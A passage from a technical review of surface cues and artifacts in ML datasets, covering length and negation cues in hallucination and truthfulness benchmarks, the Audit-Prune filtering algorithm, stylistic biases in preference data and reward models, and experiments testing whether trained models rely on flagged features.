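The audit can also miss cues that appear only when one compares the two answers to the same question. Suppose the correct answer is always exactly one word longer than the incorrect one, but answers range from 5 to 50 words. A program that picks the longer answer would always be right, yet word count would have an AUC barely above 0.5, because AUC mostly compares answers to different questions. Niven and Kao's productivity measure, which compares the two options within an item, would detect such a cue.

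### How HaluBench inherited the cue

Benchmark builders often reuse examples from older datasets, which also carries over the surface cues in them. HaluBench, a later hallucination test, contains 14,900 examples from several fields. Namjoo and colleagues found that 10,000 of them are exact copies from HaluEval QA, with the original labels. On these copied examples, the six-feature classifier had an AUC of 0.971 without seeing the questions or the source passages.

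This casts doubt on one of the more encouraging results in *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a comparison of 22 hallucination detection methods. *PARALLAX* acknowledges that HaluEval has a strong surface cue and uses HaluBench as one of two cleaner tests. It describes HaluBench's answers as freely generated by models. A check based on text similarity found no cue, but such a check can miss a difference in length.

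Two classifiers trained on labelled examples of a language model's internal activations reached an AUC of about 0.91 on HaluBench. The methods that used no labels did little better than chance. The other clean test, RAGTruth, consists of model-written answers that experts checked for errors. Every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it.

A length cue would produce this pattern, since only a method trained on the labels can learn that long answers are usually false. If the 500 HaluBench examples that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used had the same mix of sources as the full benchmark, about two thirds came from HaluEval QA. The two methods may still detect something other than length, but to show this they would have to beat a classifier given only the answer's length.

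### Negation in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A program could do well on the old multiple-choice format with tricks such as picking the odd one out, so a new version released in 2025 gives one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 790 questions. This removed the odd-one-out cue but left others, and the six-feature classifier labels 68.9% of the answers correctly.

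Most of the signal comes from negation. About a quarter of the correct answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the incorrect ones. "Nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones, and "no" appears in 195 correct and 49 incorrect ones. The z-statistics for these two words are about 7.8 and 9.3, well above the threshold of 4.96 that Gardner and colleagues used for SNLI's much larger vocabulary.

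Namjoo and colleagues also removed features to see which ones mattered. Dropping only the opening-negation feature left the AUC almost unchanged, at 0.714, because the count of negation words still covered answers that opened with a negation. Dropping both features lowered the AUC to 0.592.

Negation is less clearly an artifact in TruthfulQA. Many of its questions are about things that people wrongly believe, so the truthful answer is often a denial. For example, if a question asks whether bulls hate the colour red, the truthful answer is "no". The correlation comes partly from this choice of questions, and a test of misconceptions can't avoid it entirely. Still, a model that denied everything would score well without distinguishing false beliefs from true ones, which is a good reason for some balance between affirmative and negative answers.

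### Audit-Prune

Namjoo and colleagues restore some of that balance with Audit-Prune, an algorithm that removes the pairs that contribute most to the cues:

1. Fit the classifier to all the pairs. This gives each feature f a weight β_f. Also compute the average gap in each feature between correct and incorrect answers.
2. Score each pair by how strongly it follows the average pattern. If Δ_f is the gap between the pair's two answers in feature f, measured in standard deviations, the score is the sum of |β_f| · |Δ_f| over the features whose gap has the same sign as the average gap.
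3. Remove the pair with the highest score and refit the classifier.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the cross-validated AUC is no higher than a chosen threshold.
5. Go through the removed pairs and put back any that leave the AUC at or below the threshold. Repeat until no more pairs can return.

For example, suppose negation has a weight of 0.8 and word count a weight of 0.2, and that correct answers usually have more of both. In one pair, the correct answer has two standard deviations more negation but is one standard deviation shorter. The pair scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, because word count adds nothing when the correct answer is shorter. In another pair, the correct answer has less negation and is one standard deviation longer, so the score is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The algorithm removes the first pair long before the second. It therefore tends to cut pairs in which the correct answer has more negation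 and keep those in which it has less, so negation remains in the dataset.

With a threshold of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and put back. The AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528. Refitting after each removal was necessary to reach the threshold. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and removed them in order of score, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

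AFLite, the embedding-based filter, left an AUC of 0.603 at the same size. This comparison favours Audit-Prune because the AUC is based on the same six features that Audit-Prune uses.

Namjoo and colleagues then ranked 14 models by accuracy on the full test and on the pruned one. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. Random subsets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915, so pruning changed the ranking only slightly more than random removal usually does. This is reassuring for continuity with old results, but it isn't evidence that the pruned test is better. If some models had gained much more than others from the cues, good pruning should have changed their order. The models are also small and mostly old, such as versions of GPT-2, and the largest has 14 billion parameters.

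### How much the pruning achieves

A more direct test uses questions where the cues favor the false answer. Namjoo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 131 pairs of answers about misconceptions, each with a short, plain correct answer and a longer false answer full of negation and hedging. For a question about juice cleanses, the false answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". They then trained simple classifiers on either the full or the pruned TruthfulQA, using embeddings from nine language and embedding models, and had the classifiers choose the true answer in each new pair.

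Training on the pruned version raised accuracy on the reversed pairs for eight of the nine models, significantly for five. With embeddings from Llama 3.2, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 45.0%. Training on random subsets of the same size gave an average accuracy of 24.2%. On 131 ordinary factual questions, accuracy did not change significantly for any of the nine models.

So pruning weakened the cues that a classifier learns from the data but did not remove them all, since 45.0% is still below the 50% expected from guessing. The reversed pairs are extreme, with two or three negation words in every false answer. The experiment also concerns classifiers trained on TruthfulQA, while most developers use the benchmark only to test models.

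The low AUC applies only to the six features that Audit-Prune balanced. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that richer features may reveal further cues. They cite an earlier study in which a language model, fine-tuned on the answers without the questions, was right 83% of the time on the full binary test. Some of that accuracy may come from knowledge rather than style, because a model can know that nobody grows watermelons in their stomach without seeing the question. Repeating the experiment on the 476 pairs left after pruning would show how much of the accuracy remains.

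Pruning also changed what the test covers. Namjoo and colleagues describe the removals as broad, and each of the 37 categories kept at least one pair. But only 6 of the 22 questions about superstitions remain, 3 of 16 about nutrition, and 1 of 10 about politics, while three categories lost nothing. Removing pairs at random would have left about 13 questions about superstitions. Superstitions are central to a test of popular falsehoods, and the truthful answer to these questions is often that nothing will happen. Writing new questions whose correct answers are positive statements could balance negation without losing these topics, but someone would have to verify the new answers.

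### Fixed openings in machine-written text

Some model-written benchmarks contain cues that a reader would notice at once. DetectRL is a dataset for training and testing programs that distinguish machine-written from human-written text, such as research abstracts and restaurant reviews. In *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) searched its 56,000 machine-written entries for phrases that chatbots typically add to their answers. The figures below assume that each of the four models wrote a quarter of the entries:

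| Model | Entries with an opening such as "Here is" | Entries with any of the patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant | 94.7% | 98.5% |
| PaLM | 11.3% | 30.4% |
| Llama 2 | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| ChatGPT | 0.1% | 2.1% |

The other patterns include refusals and words repeated from the prompt. Some matches may be false positives because a few search patterns were broad. Because the models differ greatly, a cue can dominate one part of a benchmark and hardly appear in another, so an audit should count cues separately for each generator.

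Dingfelder and Riess trained RoBERTa on the Claude part and used SHAP to estimate how much each token contributed to a prediction. In a sample abstract, tokens from the opening phrase were among the ten most influential. They also put a chatbot-style opening in front of human-written texts to trick the detector into classifying them as machine-written. A detector trained on a cleaned version of the data was harder to trick this way.

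An opening like "Sure! Here is the abstract" is evidence that a chatbot wrote the text, but a student passing off the abstract as their own would delete that line. A detector that relies on it could score well on DetectRL and still fail in the cases that matter most.

To clean the data, Dingfelder and Riess deleted the refusals and cut the sentences that contained the other patterns. Where this removed too much or too little, they had GPT-4.1 mini delete only the unwanted phrases. That step could in principle add traces of a second model, so a second audit of the cleaned texts would be sensible.

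### Combining many weak cues

Many weak cues together can make a benchmark's answers predictable, even if no single cue is as obvious as these. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* tested this on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. It trained logistic regressions on the words and word pairs in each question, or on general measures such as readability, and kept the version that did best on validation data.

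The benchmarks have between two and seven possible answers, so the paper reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance:

κ = (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

With two equally common answers, an accuracy of 80% gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. With three, an accuracy of 73% gives the same value.

Kappa exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. It was above 0.6 on SpaceNLI, which tests reasoning about space, and on Corporate Lobbying, in which a model must decide whether a bill is relevant to a company. The two results may have different explanations. SpaceNLI's problems were generated from templates, which can tie particular words to a label much as a language model's writing patterns do. In Corporate Lobbying, the words in a bill reveal its subject, which is legitimate evidence of whether the bill is relevant to the company.

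The paper then compared how well 44 language models did on the questions the simple classifiers got right and on those they got wrong. Models from Meta, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the first group. After correction for testing 11 model families, the p-values for these four ranged from 0.059 to 0.089, so none was below the usual 0.05 threshold.

Even a clear difference would not prove that the models used the same words as the classifiers, because the predictable questions may be easier, as the paper acknowledges. The classifiers also learned their cues from labelled examples of each benchmark. A language model that never trained on those examples must have learned the same cues elsewhere to use them, which is plausible for a common pattern such as negation but less so for a quirk of a single dataset.

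## Length, format and style in preference data

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, with a label for the response that a judge, either a person or a language model, preferred. This differs from SNLI, where the label records how two sentences relate, and TruthfulQA, where it records whether an answer is true. Developers use preference pairs to train reward models, which score individual responses, and then train chatbots to write responses that score well. A cue in the pairs can therefore become part of a chatbot's style.

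### Regression on feature differences

Both responses answer the same prompt, so an auditor looks for differences between them that predict the choice. The standard detector is a logistic regression on those differences:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(b · (feature of A − feature of B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If b is 0.5 per standard deviation of length, a response one standard deviation longer than the other wins about 62% of the time (sigmoid(0.5) ≈ 0.62). A response two standard deviations longer wins about 73% of the time, and at equal length each response wins 50% of the time.

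For a yes/no feature, such as containing a list, only the pairs in which the two responses differ affect the estimate. If the response with the list wins 65.5% of those pairs, the coefficient b is ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. A regression with several features has a coefficient for each, which estimates that feature's association with winning when the other features are equal. Holding the others equal matters because lists also tend to make responses longer.

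Reward model training usually uses the same formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, but replaces b times the feature difference with the difference between two learned scores.

### Length in reward-model training

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three datasets with different kinds of label. People chose between answers in WebGPT, upvotes decided the winner in Stack, and in RLCD the winner was the response that a model wrote without being told to be unhelpful. The correlations in the table compare score and length among eight responses to the same prompt. The last two columns are for reward models trained on data balanced by length:

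| Dataset | Longer response won | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

Longer responses were preferred less often in WebGPT than in the other datasets, yet the model trained on WebGPT had the scores that correlated most strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by discarding pairs until a response 20 tokens longer than its alternative, for example, was preferred half the time. This removed the correlation between score and length on two datasets, but left the WebGPT model barely better than chance at picking the preferred response. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, perhaps because other features of the preferred responses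 correlate with length.

Singhal and colleagues got better accuracy by instead adding pairs that labeled a rejected response to the given prompt as better than a preferred response to a different prompt. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly on all three datasets, and the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43.

They also tracked the score difference for each pair during training, much as a data map tracks the probability of the correct label. This difference stayed near zero for most pairs. When the reward model was confident, it mostly favoured the longer response, and most of its confident errors were on pairs in which the shorter response was labelled as preferred.

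Finally, they trained chatbots with a reward that depended only on length. Language-model judges preferred these chatbots' responses to the starting model's 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 58% to 63% after training with the real reward models. The judges may themselves favour length, but the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% to 57% of the time, so training on length seems to have changed more than the length.

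### Five cues tested by rewriting

The experiments by Singhal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied newer reward models and four more cues: list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, a response with a list beat one without a list 65.5% of the time, and a response with jargon beat one without jargon 54.4% of the time.

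To isolate each cue, GPT-4o rewrote a response to add it, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions in each comparison were therefore rewritten, so traces of rewriting appear in both. Three people judged each of about 100 pairs per cue, and their majority vote determined the human preference. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

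Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three language models as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The language models chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it less often than people did.

The rewriting sometimes changed more than the cue. In the paper's example for length, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, while the long one also recommends a duration and mentions cortisol. But people judged the same pairs, so these extra differences can't by themselves explain why the models disagreed with people.

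The human verdicts on individual pairs are also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and two thirds for a two-to-one vote. Three raters choosing at random within each pair would average 75%, and the actual raters averaged 71.9% on the length pairs, although they could also vote for a tie, which lowers the chance level somewhat. The overall rates are therefore better evidence than the paper's finding that models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

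It is less clear that the training labels caused the models' biases. Lists and jargon were more common in winning responses. But length, flattery and vagueness correlated with people's choices about as strongly in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly rejected the longer version. The reward models' bias toward length probably comes from something else, such as the language models they are based on.

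### Features learned from the pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five cues in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, instead found the features from the data, by adapting Movva's 2025 sparse-autoencoder method to pairs of responses:

1. Subtract the embedding of response B from that of response A, and train the autoencoder on these differences. It has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative one that B does.
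2. Have a language model describe each feature, and keep the description only if it predicts the feature's values on 300 other pairs.
3. Fit a logistic regression of the choice on each feature, with the difference in word count as a control.

They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Here are some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
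|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

The change is the difference in A's win rate between pairs where A has more of the feature and pairs where B does. Since the order of the responses is random, a change of +19 points means that the response with more formatting wins roughly 60% of the time when the two are equally long.

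The autoencoder's features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. The 32 named features therefore account for about two thirds of the reward model's gain over chance, and the rest remains undescribed. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead builds an autoencoder into the reward model and sorts the autoencoder's features by whether they go with or against human preference.

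The first two steps need no labels, and they show which preferences can be measured with a dataset. If both responses in every pair have a list, for example, no regression can reveal a preference for lists. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses come from one model, prompted for diverse values, and differ more in content.

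The same feature can also have opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be chosen in the Reddit and LMArena data but less likely in HH-RLHF, which records choices of the more helpful or harmless response. A developer who mixes these datasets may weaken both cues or pass the stronger one on to the model.

### RewardBench 2, subset by subset

RewardBench 2 is a benchmark for reward models. Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK's search and significance tests separately on its six subsets:

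| Subset | Significant patterns | Example | Effect | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 61 | Request for personal information, answered with a refusal phrase | Wins | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | | Apologetic word, such as "sorry" | Wins | 25.5 | 89% |
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Loses | 6.39 | 82% |
| Focus | | More than three bullet points | Loses | 6.11 | 81% |
| Math | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Wins | 22.7 | 86% |
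| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headers | Wins | 2.83 | 47% |
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Loses | 2.00 | 84% |
| Precise_IF | 0 of 95 candidates | – | – | – | – |

Movva and colleagues report that choosing at random scores 25% on the Safety subset, which fits one winner among four responses. If the other subsets work the same way, a precision of 47% for winning is nearly twice the 25% expected by chance, while 82% for losing is only slightly above the expected 75%. The odds ratio for Focus is still informative, because together with the precision it implies that responses of 300 words or fewer lost only about 42% of the time.

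Ravuru and Srivastava's main text attributes the odds ratio of 161 to apologetic refusals, but their full list assigns it to refusals of requests for personal information. A precision of exactly 100% would make the odds ratio infinite, so the figure of 161 probably depends on rounding or on a small constant added to the counts. Refusing a request for personal information may be the correct response, which would make the refusal a core feature. The apology is more likely to be an artifact, and comparing refusals with and without "sorry" would help separate its effect from that of the refusal.

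In Ties, the names of the Harry Potter houses were one significant pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava call this annotation noise, but the names may be correct answers to a question about the houses.

Ravuru and Srivastava also say that the scan recovers known biases of reward models. In Focus and Ties, though, longer responses tend to lose, while the reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained favoured them. A reward model with that bias would do badly on Focus. Ravuru and Srivastava tested no reward model on RewardBench 2, so the odds ratios describe only the benchmark.

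Whether a cue is associated with winning or losing responses can greatly affect a reward model's accuracy. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena, where refusals usually lose, and it scored 8.9% on the Safety subset, far below chance. They then reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs that most strongly showed a refusal losing to unsafe content. A model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the other subsets.

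### When the cue is part of the preference

A person may well prefer an answer because it has a list, whereas a hypothesis doesn't contradict its premise because it contains "nobody". When a feature is a reason for the preference, its correlation with the label is part of what the label is meant to record, and removing it makes the reward model worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues encountered this problem when they fine-tuned reward models on pairs in which GPT-4o had added a cue to the losing response. The models' preferences moved closer to people's on jargon and vagueness. But the models had initially preferred structured responses about as often as people did, and the training pushed them below that rate, so their disagreement with people on structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

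A cue can also be a proxy for something else people value. Responses with jargon won slightly more than half the time in the training sample, but people chose the jargon version of a rewritten answer only 20.9% of the time. One explanation is that jargon often comes with expertise, which people like, and rewriting adds only the jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another, that a cue is more noticeable when it is the main difference between two responses.

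The sustainability result in Community Alignment has a similar explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely cause, because three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

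LMArena users who vote against refusals may be sincere, but a developer who wants a safe chatbot has reason to overrule their votes. Whether a cue is an artifact therefore depends partly on what the developer wants from the labels, as with the word "amazing" in film reviews.

### Length and style controls

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena and now as Arena, is a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Its rankings come from a regression in which each model has a strength β. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site, added a term for style:

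P(A wins) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ · (style of A − style of B)).

Arena's style term uses differences in length, number of Markdown headers and number of lists. Suppose model A's answers are on average one standard deviation longer than model B's, and A wins 62% of the time. Without the style term, A's estimated strength exceeds B's by 0.5. If the length coefficient γ is also 0.5, the style term accounts for the whole gap, and the two models have equal estimated strength.

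The regression can estimate γ only because lengths vary from answer to answer. If A's answers were always one standard deviation longer than B's, contests between them could not separate strength from length, and γ would have to be estimated from contests between other models.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for tone and emojis, and reported coefficients of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for Markdown headers. The length coefficient means that, between equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on the site's normalised scale would win about 56% of the time. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

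The main assumption is that nothing else links style to winning. Suppose people care only about how much useful information an answer contains, and a one-standard-deviation advantage in information adds 1 to the log-odds of winning. If the differences in information and length have a correlation of 0.5, a regression on length alone gives a coefficient of about 0.45, although nobody cares about length. Controlling for length would then lower the rating of a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful information. Arena acknowledges this kind of problem for tone, since positive answers may also be better, and describes its analysis as observational.

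A single coefficient also assumes that style matters equally to everyone. Movva and colleagues let the coefficient vary between annotators in Community Alignment and found that the choice between paragraphs and lists divided them more than any other feature. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. One can fit this preference separately for each person instead of removing it. Doing so with up to 16 conversations per annotator raised the AUC on the annotators' other choices by about one point.

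## Whether flagged features predict what models rely on

Counts, regressions and significance tests find features that predict a label in a dataset. To test whether a trained model relies on such a feature, researchers have to vary the feature, keep the correct label the same, and check whether the prediction changes. The few direct tests suggest that models rely on many flagged features, but that the strength of a feature's correlation with the label is a poor guide to how much models rely on it.

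### Testing words on their own

Gardner and colleagues tested whether words with a high z-statistic affect the predictions of ALBERT, a small variant of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. They assigned each word that occurs at least 20 times to the label for which its z was highest. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. They then gave the model each word alone, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the two probabilities for that label.

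The high-z words got a higher probability for their label than the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the smaller dataset, but they used RoBERTa for RTE, so the change of model may also have contributed.

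Averages over 50 words can't show which of those words matter. A label's high-z words include both extreme cues like "nobody" and common words with a slight skew, so the experiment only weakly supports the claim that slight skews affect models. The difference was smallest for neutral, the label whose two highest-z words are "for" and "to".

Gardner and colleagues chose these unnatural inputs because swapping words automatically in real sentences would mostly produce nonsense. They acknowledge that a model may treat the same words differently in context. A one-word input also has no correct label, so the experiment shows that the model tends to predict a particular label for a word, but doesn't establish that it relies on that word.

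### Editing the feature out of real examples

UNMASK's discovery stage ended with ten patterns in MultiNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava then tested whether BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI rely on them:

1. Take examples that have the pattern but not its usual label. Check whether the model predicts the usual label more often than it does when the pattern is absent. All ten patterns passed this screen for both models.
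2. Have GPT-4o rewrite examples that have both the pattern and its usual label, so that the pattern disappears and the label stays the same.
3. Run the pattern's code to confirm the removal. Have a second model, Qwen3-32B, label the new example without knowing the intended answer. Return failures to GPT-4o with feedback.
4. Compute the average change in the model's probability for the usual label:

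Δp = p(label | rewritten) − p(label | original).

If rewriting "Nobody is on the beach" as "The beach is deserted" lowered the probability of contradiction from 0.95 to 0.85, Δp would be −10 points. A pattern counts as exploited if the average fall is more than 3 points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. Here are the results, with Δp averaged over three training runs:

| Pattern | Odds ratio | Δp for BERT, in points | Example pairs | BERT exploits it | RoBERTa exploits it |
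|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as premise | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| A word like "never" in exactly one sentence | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Yes | Yes |
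| Any of 21 negation words in the hypothesis | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | Yes | No |
| "There", "is" etc. in the premise; "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" etc. in the premise; "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | Yes | No |
| "All", "every" etc. in the premise; "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | No | No |

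Across the ten patterns, those with higher odds ratios did not tend to have larger shifts (rank correlation −0.30). Shifts tended to be larger for patterns with higher coverage, the share of the label's examples that have the pattern (rank correlation 0.72). Ten patterns from about three families are too few for a firm conclusion, but it makes sense that a model would learn more from a cue that appears often.

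### How much the verdicts show

Ravuru and Srivastava are probably right that a high odds ratio does not guarantee reliance, but the last pattern, whose failure they cite as evidence, is a poor example. Its average shift of −7.4 points is larger than those of two patterns that passed. It failed because only 27 distinct examples were available, so the 95% confidence interval ran from about −17 to about +2 points. With the same average and spread, about 70 examples would have been enough to pass. Ravuru and Srivastava put the test's power at 0.34, which seems to assume a p-value threshold of 0.05. At the 0.01 threshold they used, the power would be about 0.13.

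The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence that models trained on the same data can differ in what they rely on. RoBERTa hardly reacted to the pattern with "there" or "is" in the premise, with a t-statistic of −0.11 across 78 pairs. The results are less clear for the other two patterns that only BERT exploited, where RoBERTa's t-statistics were −1.67 and −1.38. RoBERTa did react to the general list of negation words, so it is sensitive to negation.

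Some rewrites may have changed an example's correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 MultiNLI rewrites and judged that 5 no longer had the original label, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If a model's probability fell by 80 points on those examples and stayed the same on all the others, Δp would be −8 points, about as large as the shifts for several negation patterns. This is a worst case, since the reviewer called the five borderline. RoBERTa received the same rewrites as BERT, so if changed labels explained BERT's shifts on the three patterns where the models differ, RoBERTa should have shifted too.

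The word-overlap results have another possible explanation, because even a model that understood both sentences might lose some confidence when an entailed pair is rewritten to share fewer words. The pair is still entailed, but the relation is harder to recognise. HANS tests the opposite case, overlap without entailment. On one kind of misleading HANS case, the BERT models were right 9.5% of the time and the RoBERTa models 80.5%, although both had the verdict "exploited" for all three overlap patterns. The verdict is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a model relies on overlap.

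Two features of the design may also make the shifts larger. The originals were training examples, on which a model tends to be unusually confident, and the verdict is reached without comparing them with edits of similar size that keep the pattern. GPT-4o also removed several patterns at once when they occurred together. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this makes Δp an upper limit on any one pattern's contribution.

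A smaller shift after a repair doesn't necessarily mean the model is more robust. Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups cut the average shift by 62%, but it lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.4 points and didn't make the model more robust. Product of experts cut the shift by less, 52%, but raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8%. One possible reason is that a less confident model has smaller shifts whatever features it relies on.

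### Why no sentiment word passed

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same test on two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, using one BERT model for each. In the discovery step, they had found ten features per dataset, all sentiment words or similar phrases, with average odds ratios of about 5. They had enough examples to test eight of these features on IMDB and five on SST-2. None passed, and the average shifts were only −0.67 points on IMDB and −0.26 points on SST-2.

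They say they expected this result because sentiment words express what the label records. That is a good reason not to call the words artifacts, but it doesn't explain the lack of a shift. If a model correctly treats "superb" as praise, removing the word should make it less confident that the review is positive. The test measures whether a model depends on a feature, and a model can depend on core features too.

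Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" are part of what makes a comment toxic, much as "superb" is part of what makes a review positive. In the paper's own CivilComments results, removing these insults lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, the largest shift of the ten CivilComments features. All ten features passed for both models.

A more likely explanation for the film reviews is that other words provide the same information. An IMDB review averages 231 tokens, so one without "superb" usually contains plenty of other praise. The rewritten review must also stay positive, so some praise has to remain. The earlier word-deletion scan has the same weakness. Overlap between words is a less convincing explanation for SST-2, whose sentences average 19 tokens, though they must also keep their sentiment.

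Measuring changes in probability may also hide an effect. If removing a word lowers the log-odds of "positive" from 7 to 5, the odds fall by a factor of more than seven, but the probability falls only from 99.9% to 99.3%. This 0.6-point shift is close to the IMDB average and would fail the 3-point requirement. Measuring the change in log-odds, or removing all the flagged words together from short reviews, would help decide between these explanations.

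One of Ravuru and Srivastava's repair experiments suggests that the model uses the information in these words. When they erased the directions associated with the eight IMDB features from BERT's internal representation, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. The method is imprecise, since it also lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points, but the drop on IMDB would be surprising if the model had learned to ignore sentiment words. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the test can separate artifacts from core features.

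### Changing the premise and keeping the cue

One can also keep a suspicious hypothesis but change the premise so that a different label is correct. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this with 300 SNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly. One hypothesis, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox through a green field. In the new premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed.

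A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and be wrong on nearly every edited example it had originally labelled correctly. A RoBERTa model trained on SNLI was right on about 73% of them. That is well below its 91% on the ordinary test set, but it shows the model usually followed the new premise. A word-counting model given both sentences scored 16%, so the edits had not introduced obvious new words that gave away the answer.

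Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but in their table it was only 42% on the 50 examples whose label changed from neutral to entailment. For the other five label changes, accuracy ranged from 76% to 90%. The model may have kept treating an added detail, such as a purpose, as a sign of "neutral" even after the new premise supported it. These examples may also be harder, because the premise has to support every part of the hypothesis.

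A good score from a hypothesis-only model therefore shows that other models could ignore the premise, but not whether they do. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the comparison to more tasks and datasets, and found that full-input models sometimes rely on only part of the input. The extent of this reliance varied with the task and the data.

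A cheaper test is to shuffle the premises among the examples. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, keeps each hypothesis and label in place, gives the hypothesis a premise from another example, and computes

ΔEvi = accuracy with the original premises − accuracy with shuffled premises.

A value near zero means that the premise made no difference to the score. The results, in percentage points, depended heavily on the model:

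| Model | SNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | −1.0 | 13 |
| ELECTRA-small | 25.6 | 64.3 |
| SciBERT | 26.4 | 65.8 |
| DistilBERT | 29.5 | 64.2 |
| BERT | 36.7 | 68.1 |

The logistic regression gained nothing from the premise because it could not compare the two sentences. A reader who saw only the first row would wrongly conclude that SNLI's labels don't depend on the premise, so Shao recommends repeating any near-zero result with stronger models.

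That precaution isn't always enough. In a version of HotpotQA with automatically assigned labels, three stronger models also had values near zero, but 578 of the 600 test examples had the same label. A model that always gave that label would be right 96% of the time, with or without the evidence. Shao also built an artificial dataset in which a metadata check looked moderately reassuring even though the evidence had no effect, but found no natural benchmark like it.

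A high value is also easy to overinterpret. It can show that a model uses the premise, but not that it does so in the right way. Shuffling destroys the word overlap between premise and hypothesis, so a model that relied entirely on overlap would also lose a lot of accuracy.

### How easily a model can extract a feature

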